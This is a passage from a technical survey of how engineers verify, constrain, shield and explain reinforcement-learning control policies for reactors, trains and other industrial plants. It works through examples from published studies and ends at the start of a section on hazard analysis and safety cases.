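Engineers can allow for some mismatch between the model and the plant in the proof. In the tank example, suppose the next error is 0.5e + w, where w is an unknown disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. If the error starts within ±0.2, it stays there, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. This holds for any real tank whose error differs from the model's prediction by at most 0.1 at each step. Allowing a disturbance of up to 0.5 would cover more tanks, but would guarantee only that the error stays within ±1. The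 engineers still need evidence from the plant that the limit they chose for w is large enough.

Somebody also has to write down the property before a tool can prove it. A verifier could have found the strange heater rule in Montana and colleagues' submarine policy only if somebody had already thought to forbid it. It is also hard to say when some actions, such as closing a valve in a gas network, should be forbidden.

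Correct diagnosis is especially hard to express as a formal property. The network receives only measurements, so to verify the requirement "if there is a leak, report a leak", engineers would have to specify which combinations of measurements mean there is a leak. If they could do this completely, they would already have a diagnosis program. A leak and a faulty sensor can also produce the same readings, and then no rule based on those readings alone can always be right.

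Engineers can prove more limited properties. Collins Aerospace supplied VNN-COMP with networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last, based on 400 to 800 inputs. The contest used three types of property:

- robustness, which limits how much the estimate may change when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%
- monotonicity, which requires the estimate to move in the expected direction when an input moves steadily one way
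- if-then rules, which require the estimate to lie in a certain range when the inputs lie in certain ranges

A network can be robust and still give the wrong diagnosis. If it labels a late relay in a railway point machine as normal, a robustness proof might show only that it gives the same wrong answer for all similar recordings. An if-then rule can be more useful when the physics is clear. For example, engineers could require that the network never reports "normal" when pressure and water level are both falling quickly while radiation outside the cooling circuit rises. Proving this would rule out one serious mistake, but the network could still name the wrong fault.

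### A learned agent that helps to find a proof

Researchers at Swansea University use reinforcement learning to help prove that the conventional software in railway interlockings is safe. Interlockings are the computers that make sure trains have safe routes through a section of track. According to the university's *Can machine learning be applied to automated invariant finding during verification?*, interlockings have the highest safety integrity level. An early project, *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Railway Interlocking Verification*, used the control program of a pedestrian crossing.

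In *Effective Candidate Invariant Generation Using GPGPUs and Optimisations*, Lloyd-Roberts, Pantekis and colleagues study a Siemens interlocking program with 6,452 true-or-false variables. This gives 2⁶⁴⁵² possible states, too many for any computer to check one by one, so engineers use induction. They prove that every starting state is safe and that no safe state can lead to an unsafe one in a single step, so the program can never become unsafe.

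The second check can raise false alarms, because it includes states that the program can never reach. Lloyd-Roberts and colleagues illustrate this with a small program that contains two rules:

next x = (not x) and y

next y = y

A program has the safety requirement "x or y", and both variables start as true. Since y never changes, the program is always safe. A state with x true and y false would also meet the requirement, but one step later both variables would be false. Induction therefore gives a false alarm, even though the program can never reach either state. The false alarm disappears if the proof includes the fact that y is always true. A fact that holds in every reachable state is called an invariant.

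Finding useful invariants in a large program can take an experienced engineer a great deal of work. Lloyd-Roberts and colleagues therefore use proximal policy optimization to train an agent to explore the program. The agent sets the program's inputs and is rewarded for reaching new states. Another program then looks for pairs of statements that had the same truth value in every state visited, or opposite truth values in every state visited. In the small example, "y and not x" always has the same truth value as "not x or not y". This is possible only if y is true, so the pair yields the missing invariant.

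These patterns are only candidates, because the agent recorded up to 30 million states of the Siemens program, a negligible fraction of the total, and a pattern in them could be a coincidence. A conventional proof system must check each candidate before the proof can use it. If the agent explores badly, the researchers may get useless candidates or miss good ones, but this cannot make an unsafe interlocking pass. The final proof depends on the checker, the safety requirement and the model of the program. That model is a direct translation of the program's logic, so it is much easier to get right than a model of a reactor's physics.

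Signalling engineers can also improve the search for invariants. In *Improving Railway Safety* (Lloyd-Roberts, James et al., 2023), a group of engineers explored candidate invariants through visualisations, and their knowledge of the field led to suggested improvements to the machine learning.

The main difficulty in the Siemens study was the number of pairs to compare. Graphics processors calculated the correlations 21 to 318 times as fast as ordinary processors, and *Scaling Invariant Generation Using State Space Embeddings and GPU Streaming* (Lloyd-Roberts, Pantekis and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to several machines. The Siemens study did not evaluate the learned exploration, so it does not show whether the agent finds better invariants than a program that chooses inputs at random.

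## Constraints and shields around a policy

Engineers who cannot prove that a trained network is safe can build the safety limit into the training problem, or enforce it with a smaller component between the policy and the plant that changes dangerous commands.

### A limit on the average

In ordinary training, the designer subtracts a penalty for dangerous behaviour and has to choose its size, which caused Tunkle and colleagues such trouble with their reactor drums. Constrained training replaces this choice with a limit. The agent receives a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for every step with a temperature out of range. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with heating a building, states the problem as

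maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c(π) its expected total cost and d the limit. The usual method combines the two into one score:

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier λ as a penalty weight on violations, learned during training, which rises while the policy exceeds the limit and can fall once the policy is cautious enough. Since λ accumulates past violations, it behaves like the integral term of a PID controller and can overshoot in the same way. The policy may then swing between too much risk and too much caution.

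The limit applies to the average cost over many runs. If 999 runs have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 10, the average is 0.01, so the policy meets a limit of 0.01 even if the one bad run wrecked the plant.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) applied constrained training to a simulated 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. The agent chose the power output, and three PID controllers moved the equipment to deliver it. The agent had to follow demand while keeping two temperatures in the second salt circuit within limits that changed over time. It was trained using proximal policy optimization with a multiplier for each limit. Both multipliers started at zero and could only rise, which was meant to prevent swings. After 21,600 training runs, the agent was then tested on 30 new demand curves and compared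 with agents trained with fixed penalties.

| Penalty weight | Share of time outside a limit |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 37.0% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.2% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% |
| Learned | 0.15% |

The learned weights did best, though a well-chosen fixed weight came close. The main benefit of learning the weights was not having to search for one by hand.

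Sun and colleagues wanted a high probability that a whole run stays within the limits, which is a stronger requirement than a good average. They used the fact that the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. If a policy averages 0.01 violating steps per run, at least 99% of its runs have none. But a violation rate of 0.15% means about 3.4 violating steps per 2,250-step run, and the bound guarantees nothing when the average is above 1. The violations could have been spread over all 30 runs or concentrated in a few.

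The agent was trained in a fast approximation of the reactor simulator because the full simulator takes days to compute a single run. When the researchers moved the agent to the full simulator, they also limited how quickly it could change the power. The agent followed demand well until a temperature approached its limit. Its commands then began to oscillate, and other parts of the simulated plant became unstable. Sun and colleagues suspect that the approximation, built from smooth changes in power, did not reproduce how sharply a reactor responds to abrupt ones.

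Newer methods oscillate less, but they still aim to meet the limit on average and do not guarantee it for each run. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that existing methods oscillate and often break their limits. Their method adjusts the multiplier λ with a control-engineering technique that estimates and cancels disturbances. It reduced violations by up to 74%, which left about a quarter of them in the best case.

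### Safe sets

A shield checks each action rather than the policy's average behavior. This requires identifying the states from which the system can still avoid a violation. For example, a train at full speed just short of a red signal has not yet broken a rule, but it cannot stop before passing the signal.

The safe set is the set of states from which some action always leads back into the set. A program can compute it by starting with S₀, all the states that are within the limits now, and repeatedly removing those with no way to stay inside:

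Sₙ₊₁ = the states in Sₙ from which some action keeps every possible next state in Sₙ

When a round removes nothing, the remaining states form the safe set.

A hypothetical train has d blocks of track left and a speed of v blocks per step, up to 3. At each step it can change its speed by 1 before it moves. S₀ contains every state with d of at least 0. At v = 2 and d = 0, the train runs past the end of the track even if it brakes to a speed of 1, so the first round removes this state. At v = 3 and d = 2, braking leads to the state just removed, so the second round removes this state as well. The state v = 3 and d = 3 remains because the train can slow to 2, then 1, then 0, and stop at the end of the track. A shield that checked only one step ahead would accept v = 3 and d = 2, although the train can no longer stop in time.

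If the plant starts in the safe set and the shield allows only actions that keep it there, the plant never leaves that set. This holds whatever actions the policy proposes, so engineers can retrain the policy without repeating the proof. Statistical evidence from test runs, by contrast, is no longer valid after the policy is updated.

The difficult part is computing the set of safe states. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that one general method becomes infeasible above about four state variables. Faster methods describe the set with simple shapes, which can leave out safe states and make the shield more cautious than necessary. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) estimates the set from data. It proposes a larger set from some runs and checks it on separate runs before the shield may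 use it. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic.

Some shields also deliberately accept a small risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program calculates the risk of every action in a small grid world with lava and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001. The shielded agents had a few violations. An unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but continued to commit violations throughout training.

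### What to do with a rejected action

Krasowski and colleagues compare three ways a shield can deal with unsafe actions: replace the action with any safe one, move it to the nearest safe one, or restrict the policy's choices in advance. They tested all three on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. None of the shielded agents broke a limit, while the unshielded ones still did after their training levelled off.

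Replacement gave the highest average reward on the quadrotor, although it ignores how close the new action is to the one the policy chose. Agents that were also penalized each time the shield intervened did better, and earned more than the average unshielded agent, so a shield does not necessarily reduce performance. However, both systems are small and have accurate models, and the researchers could compute a safe set for each.

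Moving an action to the nearest safe one often relies on a barrier function, h. This gives each state a number that is negative if the state is unsafe. The shield allows an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − a) h(state)

where a is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. In words, one step may use up at most the fraction a of the remaining margin. With a = 0.1, a margin of 100 is still at least 90 after one step and 81 after two. The margin can shrink towards zero, but a step that leaves part of a positive margin can never make it negative. A small a makes the shield step in early and gently, while an a close to 1 lets the policy use nearly the whole margin at once.

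The condition protects the plant only if some available action always satisfies it. Suppose h is the distance to a stopping point and a = 0.1. A train 50 metres away at 20 m/s would have to be at least 45 metres away a second later. Even under full braking it covers almost 20 metres in that second, so no action satisfies the condition. A better h is the distance left minus the distance needed to stop. Krasowski and colleagues warn that barrier functions are hard to find, and finding one is probably even harder for a reactor or a gas network.

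A predictive safety filter plans ahead, so it needs no formula. At each step it looks for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's choice, keeps the system within its limits and ends in a known safe region. If it finds none, it continues with its previous plan. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) trains several neural networks to predict the system and requires each plan to be safe according to all of them. The method assumes that a safe backup policy exists, that disturbances are bounded and that the predictions are accurate enough. It had far fewer violations than constrained training, but reached zero only with the addition of a rough physical model.

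### A train on wet rail

A train travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a point it must not pass. Its brakes take effect after a delay of 1 second and then slow it by 0.8 m/s². The stopping distance is

20 × 1 + 20² / (2 × 0.8) = 20 + 250 = 270 metres

A shield can let the policy control a train without restriction until 270 metres remain, then apply the brakes. A short proof shows that the train stops in time if it decelerates at 0.8 m/s² or more.

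If the rail is wet and the train can brake at only 0.6 m/s², it needs 20 + 400/1.2, or about 353 metres, to stop. It passes the point at 10 m/s and stops 83 metres beyond it. The proof is still correct, but it assumed stronger braking than the wet rail allows.

The engineers could assume 0.6 m/s² from the start, but the train would then brake 83 metres too early on every dry day. An adaptive shield, like the one for a train on an unknown slope, can reduce this margin by estimating conditions during the journey. Grip is harder to estimate than slope, because low grip may become apparent only when the train brakes hard.

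Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the speedometer shows 19 m/s when the train is travelling at 20 m/s, the shield calculates a stopping distance of about 245 metres. The train then overshoots by 25 metres even on dry rail.

### Adjusting the target

In many plants the policy sets a target and conventional controllers carry it out, as with the offshore compressors. A reference governor suits this arrangement because it adjusts the target before it reaches the plant. In a common version, r is the target the policy wants, v the last target the governor accepted, and the new target is

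v + κ(r − v)

The governor applies a fraction κ of the change in target set by the policy, using the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which a model predicts no violation. If the plant is at 80% power, the policy's target is 100% and the model predicts a violation above 90%, then κ is 0.5 and the plant receives a target of 90%.

Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, put a governor between a learned supervisor and a simulated 280-megawatt molten-salt reactor. The supervisor, trained with soft actor-critic, plans the power for every hour of the coming month and decides when to shut down for pump maintenance. The governor enforces three limits:

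- at least 720 kg of salt a second through the primary pump
- at least 1,000 kg a second through the secondary pump
- at most 890 K (617 °C) at the secondary outlet of the heat exchanger

The governor predicts the effect of each target with a fast approximate model, while a detailed simulator represents the plant. In a demonstration, the requested power would have pushed the outlet temperature over 890 K, so the governor lowered the target. But the fast model slightly underestimated the temperature during the power change, and the temperature in the detailed simulator still exceeded the limit.

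The fast model's average error in reactor power was below 1% over a simulated year. Its larger errors came when power was changing, which is also when the plant is more likely to approach a limit. Lim and colleagues conclude that the model is unsuitable for operation very close to the limits, where accurate predictions are most important for a governor.

They also simulated a sudden temperature change at the steam generator. The original system measured only the reactor's power, which the PID controllers kept on target, so it could not have detected the change. The researchers added a measurement of the secondary pump's flow and retrained the fast model on similar events. The temperature still exceeded 890 K when the change occurred, because the governor had no advance data about it, and again later, because the model underestimated the temperature. They suggest setting the governor's limit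 a little below the real one. That margin would have to be based on the model's errors during such events rather than its average error over the year.

### Handing over to a backup controller

Another design, which control engineers call the Simplex architecture, switches to a conventional backup controller when the policy's choice fails a check. The old rule-based controller at Darmstadt was a backup of this kind.

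Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, tested the design on load-following in a simulated pressurized water reactor. The controller adjusts the boron concentration to keep the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core within 5 percentage points of its target. They trained a neural network to imitate a model predictive controller that plans 30 minutes ahead and can take up to a minute per decision. The training was supervised and used no reward, but the safety arrangement would work equally well around a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

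A program predicts what the network's proposed actions would do and calls the expert if it cannot certify them as safe. The following results come from 500 long simulated runs per network, with 20 trained networks of each design.

| | Network alone | Network with backup |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that stayed within the limit | All but a few percent | At least 99.8% |
| Average speed compared with the expert | 15 times as fast | 6.8 times as fast |

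The expert took over in fewer than 1.6% of steps. On unfamiliar demand patterns, the networks alone did much worse, but the best design with a backup still kept more than 98% of runs within the limit. Checking and occasional replanning more than halved the speed advantage. The test is also favourable because the expert plans with the same equations that simulate the reactor.

A backup that needs a minute is acceptable here, since each planned boron action lasts ten minutes. On the train, it would be useless.

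### Decisions that arrive late

A correct action can become unsafe if it arrives late. At 20 m/s, an extra half second of computing adds 10 metres to the stopping distance. This problem doesn't appear in most training because the simulator waits for the agent to choose an action.

Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, changed a motorway driving simulator so that traffic kept moving while the agent was deciding. They had trained the agent using DDPG, without any delay. It left its lane in 0.01% of cases with no delay, 23% with a fixed delay of 0.2 seconds, and 54% with a fixed delay of 0.3 seconds.

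The researchers then added a switch that handed control to one of two simple rule-based controllers if the agent's information had not arrived by a deadline of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. They described the switch as a timed automaton, a model of states and clocks, and estimated its transition probabilities from simulations and an assumed pattern of delays. A program then searched for the mix of deadlines and controllers that best balanced several safety measures.

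The table shows the results for random delays. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the one in front if neither changed speed. In 10% of cases it was shorter than the value given.

| Average delay | Time to collision, agent alone | With switch | Lane departures, agent alone | With switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 17.6 s | 17.3 s | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 s | 14.5 s | 23.7 s | 11.5% | 17.2% |
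| 0.3 s | 12.7 s | 37.7 s | 28.5% | 35.7% |

For the longer delays, the switch made collisions with the car in front much less likely, but at 0.1 seconds it made them more likely. It also increased lane departures at every delay. The backup controllers kept their distance well but were poor at staying in lane, so simplicity alone does not show that a controller is safe.

A similar deadline that triggers the brakes should work better on a train, because a train can't drift out of a lane. A gas kick in a well is harder to handle, because no single action is safe every time the policy misses its deadline.

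### What a shield depends on

A shield moves trust from the policy to a smaller component. The braking rule above fits on one line, and engineers can test and review it in ways they cannot with a network. This is a gain if the component stays small. A filter that plans with several neural networks is itself partly a component that engineers cannot check in those ways.

The guarantee then depends on the plant model, the sensors and whether the plant can still take a safe action. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover all relevant behaviour of the real system and to account for disturbances and the engineers' uncertainty. The model can be much simpler than a training simulator, provided it is conservative. If it is too conservative, though, the safe set may shrink until the plant can hardly operate.

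The shield should also have its own sensors where possible. If it shares a temperature sensor with the policy and the sensor sticks at a low value, the policy may try to increase power and the shield will allow it. Designers keep protection systems separate from control systems for the same reason, and a shield that runs on the policy's computer cannot replace a separate protection system.

A shield limits harmful actions but does not correct a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a diagnosis program mistakes a failing coolant pump for a faulty flow sensor, and the policy keeps the reactor at full power. When the temperature nears its limit, the shield will reduce power to keep the reactor within its limits, but the pump will still be failing and the crew may be looking for a faulty sensor. The range check in the formaldehyde plant had the same weakness.

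### When the shield does most of the work

If a shield intervenes often, the policy may be contributing very little. Zhao's dummy metro driver, for example, could still complete its trip with constant corrections. The useful comparison is therefore between the learned policy and a simple controller with the same shield. To justify its training, the shielded policy has to save energy or time compared with the shielded controller.

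A low intervention rate is therefore a good sign, but it doesn't show that the policy can manage emergencies. If a plant has trouble 1% of the time and the shield steps in 1% of the time, the policy may be handling all of the routine operation and none of the trouble. Such a policy could still be worthwhile if it is meant to save fuel.

Frequent interventions also make safety depend more on the shield's assumptions. If Zhao's metro shield made a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000 interventions, a failure would occur about once every 250 journeys with the policy that needed 40.7 corrections per journey, and about once every 110,000 with the one that needed 0.09. Most corrections are probably minor, so the true difference in risk may be smaller. Still, a better policy makes the system safer even when the shield's formal guarantee is the same.

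## Explaining a policy or replacing it with a readable one

Proofs and shields do not make a policy more readable. Engineers who want to know why it acts a certain way can either keep the neural network and explain it after training or replace it with something people can read, such as a decision tree, a formula or a short program.

### Scoring the influence of each sensor

SHAP, a popular explanation method, scores how much each input influenced a policy's action. It uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP uses them to divide the difference between the policy's action and its average action among the sensors.

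In an invented example, a policy sets a compressor's output from the air pressure and the forecast demand. Its average output is 20%. Pressure is now low and demand high, and the policy chooses 80%. To divide the extra 60 points, a program runs the network with some of the actual inputs replaced by typical ones:

| Actual inputs used | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Low pressure only | 50% |
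| High demand only | 30% |
| Both | 80% |

Low pressure adds 30 points if the program restores it first and 50 if it restores it second, so its score is 40. High demand adds 10 or 30, so its score is 20. For p inputs, the score of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes j, and v(S) is the average output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. Ten inputs form 1,024 possible sets and 38 inputs form about 275 billion, so programs try only a sample of the sets, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

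SHAP scores also depend on the values used to replace the inputs. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, applied SHAP to signals from the PUR-1 research reactor. The usual replacement, a long-run average, would make the reactor's power appear to jump instantly, so they instead replaced the power and rod positions with their values at the start of each time window.

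### Plausible and faithful explanations

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a policy to run three air compressors at a tool factory. In a simulation of one day of recorded demand, the policy used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. The researchers calculated SHAP scores for 120 random states. Pressure generally had the most influence, followed by the demand forecast for the next five seconds. A second method, which measures how much a tiny change in each input changes the action, gave a similar ranking. In one configuration, the two methods disagreed about whether the forecast mattered more than one compressor's current load.

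The researchers considered the ranking plausible because pressure reflects the balance between supply and demand. This compares the explanation with their idea of a good controller, which is different from checking whether it is faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an explanation as faithful if it reflects what the model actually does, regardless of what a human would do with the same input. The agreement between the two methods is some evidence of faithfulness. Bezold and colleagues also varied the forecast at fixed pressures and plotted the policy's actions. Those plots show the network's real behaviour, but only for the inputs tested.

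They repeated the SHAP analysis on an agent trained for only five rounds, and SHAP ranked a compressor's load above the pressure. They concluded that explanations are informative only when the policy is already reasonably good. The result could equally count in favour of SHAP, since engineers would want an explanation to show when a bad policy relies on the wrong input.

A study of fault diagnosis has a similar gap. In *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2022) used supervised learning to train a program to locate and size simulated coolant leaks from 38 measurements. For medium-sized leaks, the most influential measurements were the water levels in the reactor vessel, steam generator and pressurizer. They then confirmed that the top five measurements differ from leak to leak. This shows that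 those measurements contain useful information, but not that the program depends on them more than on the others.

A common test of faithfulness removes the inputs that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the agent's performance drops, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Another test keeps only those inputs and checks whether the output stays the same. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

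Two tests of an explanation can disagree when sensors are redundant. Suppose a policy cuts a reactor's power by 10 points if either of two temperature sensors reads high, and by 2 more if the coolant flow is low. With both temperatures high and the flow low, the cut is 12 points. Resetting one temperature sensor to normal changes nothing, because the other still triggers the cut, while resetting the flow sensor changes the cut by 2, so flow is the better explanation by this test. But one high temperature alone produces a cut of 10 points and low flow alone only 2, so temperature is the better explanation by the second test. SHAP assigns 5 points to each temperature sensor and 2 to the flow sensor.

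Some researchers check only whether the scores add up to the output. Scores of 12, 0 and 0 would pass that check too, although they attribute nothing to two of the three sensors.

A stronger test uses a case where the correct explanation is known. Dahm and colleagues replaced one, two or five of PUR-1's signals with recordings that made the running reactor appear to shut down. Their system detected the false data with more than 93% accuracy and identified which signals were false. It combined SHAP with fixed rules about how control rods and neutron counts should change together, so the result doesn't show how well SHAP would do alone. The system also explained errors in a forecast, whereas a plant operator would want to know why a policy chose an action.

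Operators need information that lets them judge for themselves when a diagnosis is wrong, as Shin and Lee argue in *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

Even a faithful explanation of one decision does not guarantee anything about the policy's other decisions. A policy might respond correctly to temperature in all 120 states that engineers examine and ignore it in a state they did not examine.

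### Copying a network into a decision tree

In policy extraction, engineers train a simple model to copy the network's decisions. *ReShap* (2026) fits decision trees and linear formulas to the states that a trained policy visits, as a way of explaining the policy. Montana and colleagues did something similar with their submarine policy. If the tree is to run the plant itself, a single fit is usually not enough, because the tree's small mistakes lead to states that the network never visited. Engineers therefore repeat the process:

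1. Run the trained network in the simulator and record each state and action.
2. Fit a decision tree to these records.
3. Run the tree in the simulator and record the states it reaches.
4. Look up the network's action for each of these states, add the results to the records and fit a new tree.

They repeat the last two steps until the tree performs well. Suppose a network always starts braking a train 400 metres before a station. Its records contain no train at full speed 300 metres away, so a tree that brakes slightly late has no example for that situation until the fourth step adds one.

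The fit should also give more weight to states where a mistake does more harm. One suitable weight uses the action values from training:

w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Each state s is weighted by the difference in value between its best and worst actions. Suppose the records contain 990 states in which a train is cruising and a wrong action loses 0.1 in value, and 10 in which it is approaching a red signal and a wrong action loses 100. A tree that is wrong only in the 10 signal states is 99% accurate but loses 1,000 in total, while one that is wrong in 100 of the cruising states is 90% accurate but loses only 10. Without weights, the fitting program would select the first tree. The weights are only as accurate as the network's estimates of Q, which may be poor in states it rarely visited.

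Decision trees extracted from a learned policy can have rare failures that ordinary tests miss. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used VIPER, a 2018 extraction method, to copy deep Q-networks into 21 trees that balance a pole on a cart. They could not prove any of the trees safe for 200 steps, and for 20 of them they found starting positions that led to real failures. One of the best trees failed from 12 of 100 million random starting positions, so a tester would need about 25 million random runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The failures could come from the original network or from the copying.

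### Searching for a program and a proof together

An earlier approach made the proof part of the search. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a network that keeps a pendulum upright. They look for a program of the form

a = θ₁η + θ₂ω

where a is the control action, η the pendulum's angle and ω its angular speed. The search starts with both θ values at zero. It runs the program in the simulator, compares its actions with the network's in the states it reaches, and adjusts the values to reduce the difference. Any unsafe state incurs a large penalty, so the search favours a safe program over an exact copy. The result was a = −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes the pendulum back harder the further it leans and the faster it falls.

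A solver then looks for an invariant, which here takes the form of a function E with three properties:

- E is positive in every unsafe state
- E is zero or negative in every starting state
- E never increases from one step to the next

If such a function exists, E can never become positive, so the pendulum can never reach an unsafe state. If the solver fails, the method uses the problem cases to search for another program. The proof covers unlimited time, but it applies to a model that approximates the pendulum's equations with polynomials.

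Zhu and colleagues kept the network in control and used the program as a shield. The program takes over only if the network's next action would leave the states where E is at most zero. In the pendulum simulations, the program never took over. They did not try to prove the network itself safe, because a proof about a simple copy does not apply to the original.

### Repairing a tree with counterexamples

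VESPA, which König and colleagues published in November 2026, uses failed proofs to improve a policy. It starts with a decision tree, which in this case the researchers trained directly with proximal policy optimization instead of copying a neural network.

The verifier uses reachability analysis, starting with a box that contains all the initial states. Each test in the tree compares one measurement with a threshold, which splits the box into smaller boxes, and the tree assigns one action to each. Bound propagation through a neural network is usually approximate, but these splits are exact, so only the model of the system can make the boxes too large.

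Training from an unsafe state is useless because the failure has already happened, so when a box reaches one, VESPA traces the box back to states where a different action might still help. In the pole task, it goes back ten steps. Half of the new training runs start from these earlier states and half start normally, so that the tree still handles ordinary cases. The verifier then checks the new tree, and VESPA discards it if the proof has become weaker.

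The researchers tested VESPA on two standard exercises, keeping a pole upright on a moving cart and getting a car with a weak engine out of a valley by rocking it back and forth. They compared VESPA with the same loop without counterexamples, in which all training runs started normally.

| | Cart and pole | Car in a valley |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 2 |
| Requirement | No failure in 200 steps | Reach the goal within 200 steps |
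| Proved before | 63.8 steps on average | 55.7% of starting regions on average |
| Proved with VESPA | At least 92.7 steps on average | All starting regions in 53 of 60 runs |
| Proved without counterexamples | At least 85.2 steps on average | All starting regions in 46 of 60 runs |
| Average score before and after VESPA | 496 and 423 | 84 and 92 |

Most of the improvement came from further training and keeping the best verified tree, since the loop without counterexamples achieved much of it too. Counterexamples sped this up. In the pole task, VESPA needed two rounds to reach a level that took the other loop ten. The final difference may be larger than the table shows, because 40 of VESPA's 48 pole runs stopped when the verifier ran out of memory, as did 26 of the other loop's 48.

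No pole policy received a proof for all 200 steps, and the longer proofs reduced performance. The average number of steps before a failure, capped at 500, fell by 15%. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because the new training runs ended after 200 steps, so the tree was not trained for what came later.

Neither exercise resembles an industrial plant. Both have exactly known equations, no random disturbances and at most four state variables, compared with about a dozen for even a simple reactor model.

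### Operating a reactor without learning

Engineers can also write the policy themselves. Lauren Fortier, a doctoral student at MIT, automates reactor operations with finite state automata. An automaton has a fixed list of states and a list of events that move it from one state to another. For example, it might go from "pumps starting" to "raising power" when the flow is high enough, and to "inserting rods" if a pump fails. Idaho National Laboratory's *Programming for cost efficiency* compares the tool to a flow chart.

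Fortier's thesis, *Development of a Supervisory Control System as a Transition Technology*, explains that engineers can prove certain properties of such a controller. One is that it is nonblocking, meaning it can finish its task from any state it reaches. Another is controllability, meaning it never relies on preventing an event it cannot prevent, such as a pump failure. Her controllers carried out operating procedures on simulators of light water reactors. Fortier (2025) also reports a successful demonstration using the systems and procedures of MIT's research reactor.

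According to MIT MechE's *Working to automate nuclear plant operations*, Fortier avoids machine learning because she thinks engineers lack the tools to validate it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory also preferred automata for a planned reactor. It considered search methods based on the principle behind the Bellman equation too risky for the project's schedule because industry had rarely used them.

These proofs cover the order of discrete steps, not whether the pressure will stay within its limits while a valve is open. Fortier leaves continuous adjustments to ordinary feedback controllers. Lee and Kim divided the work similarly, using a learned agent only for boron dilution.

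### What readable rules cost and what they miss

Simple rules may perform worse on a plant whose response changes with its condition. In *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, Ibrahim and Lim (2025) tested a soft actor-critic agent on a simulated reactor's turbine valve against a PID controller and a fuzzy-logic controller, which uses if-then rules that can apply partially. They tuned both conventional controllers by automatic search. The agent met every limit in eight fixed scenarios, while the conventional controllers broke limits in some of the most severe ones.

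However, the evidence is mixed. When Ibrahim and Lim repeated the tests with three random seeds, all three controllers had the same pass-or-fail results. In the Korean start-up experiments, PID controllers with learned settings outperformed the fully learned ones, so learning can improve a readable controller without replacing it.

Larger trees are also harder to read. König and colleagues' trees have seven levels, which allows up to 128 branches. A reviewer can follow any one branch through its seven questions, but will struggle to see how all the branches work together over hundreds of steps. A tree for a plant with dozens of measurements could be far larger.

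Being able to read a policy is different from being able to prove what it will do. Engineers have proved that a neural network steers a simulated robot around an obstacle for 30 decisions, although nobody can read how the network makes them. A one-line rule that opens a relief valve at 150 bar is easy to read, but it is unsafe if the vessel can withstand only 140 bar.

Reading a policy also tends to catch different mistakes from trying to prove it safe. Montana and colleagues found their policy's strange heater rule by reading a tree, without having to specify in advance what they were looking for. A reader would be unlikely to notice that a tree fails from 12 starting positions in 100 million, but those failures are enough to prevent a verifier from proving the tree safe.

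## Hazard analysis, standards and regulators

Before a learned policy can run in a plant, the owner usually has to persuade a regulator or an independent assessor that the plant will be acceptably safe. Tests, proofs, shields and readable copies each provide part of the evidence, and the owner combines them in a safety case. A safety case is commonly defined as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*).

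Engineers first identify hazards, such as too much pressure in a vessel. They then turn each hazard into requirements for particular parts of the plant. For example, the controller might have to keep the pressure below 120 bar, and the shutdown system to act at 140 bar. Next, they gather evidence that each part meets its requirements. Finally, they write down how the evidence addresses each hazard and list all their assumptions, so that an assessor can look for gaps.

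### Finding hazards in a learned task

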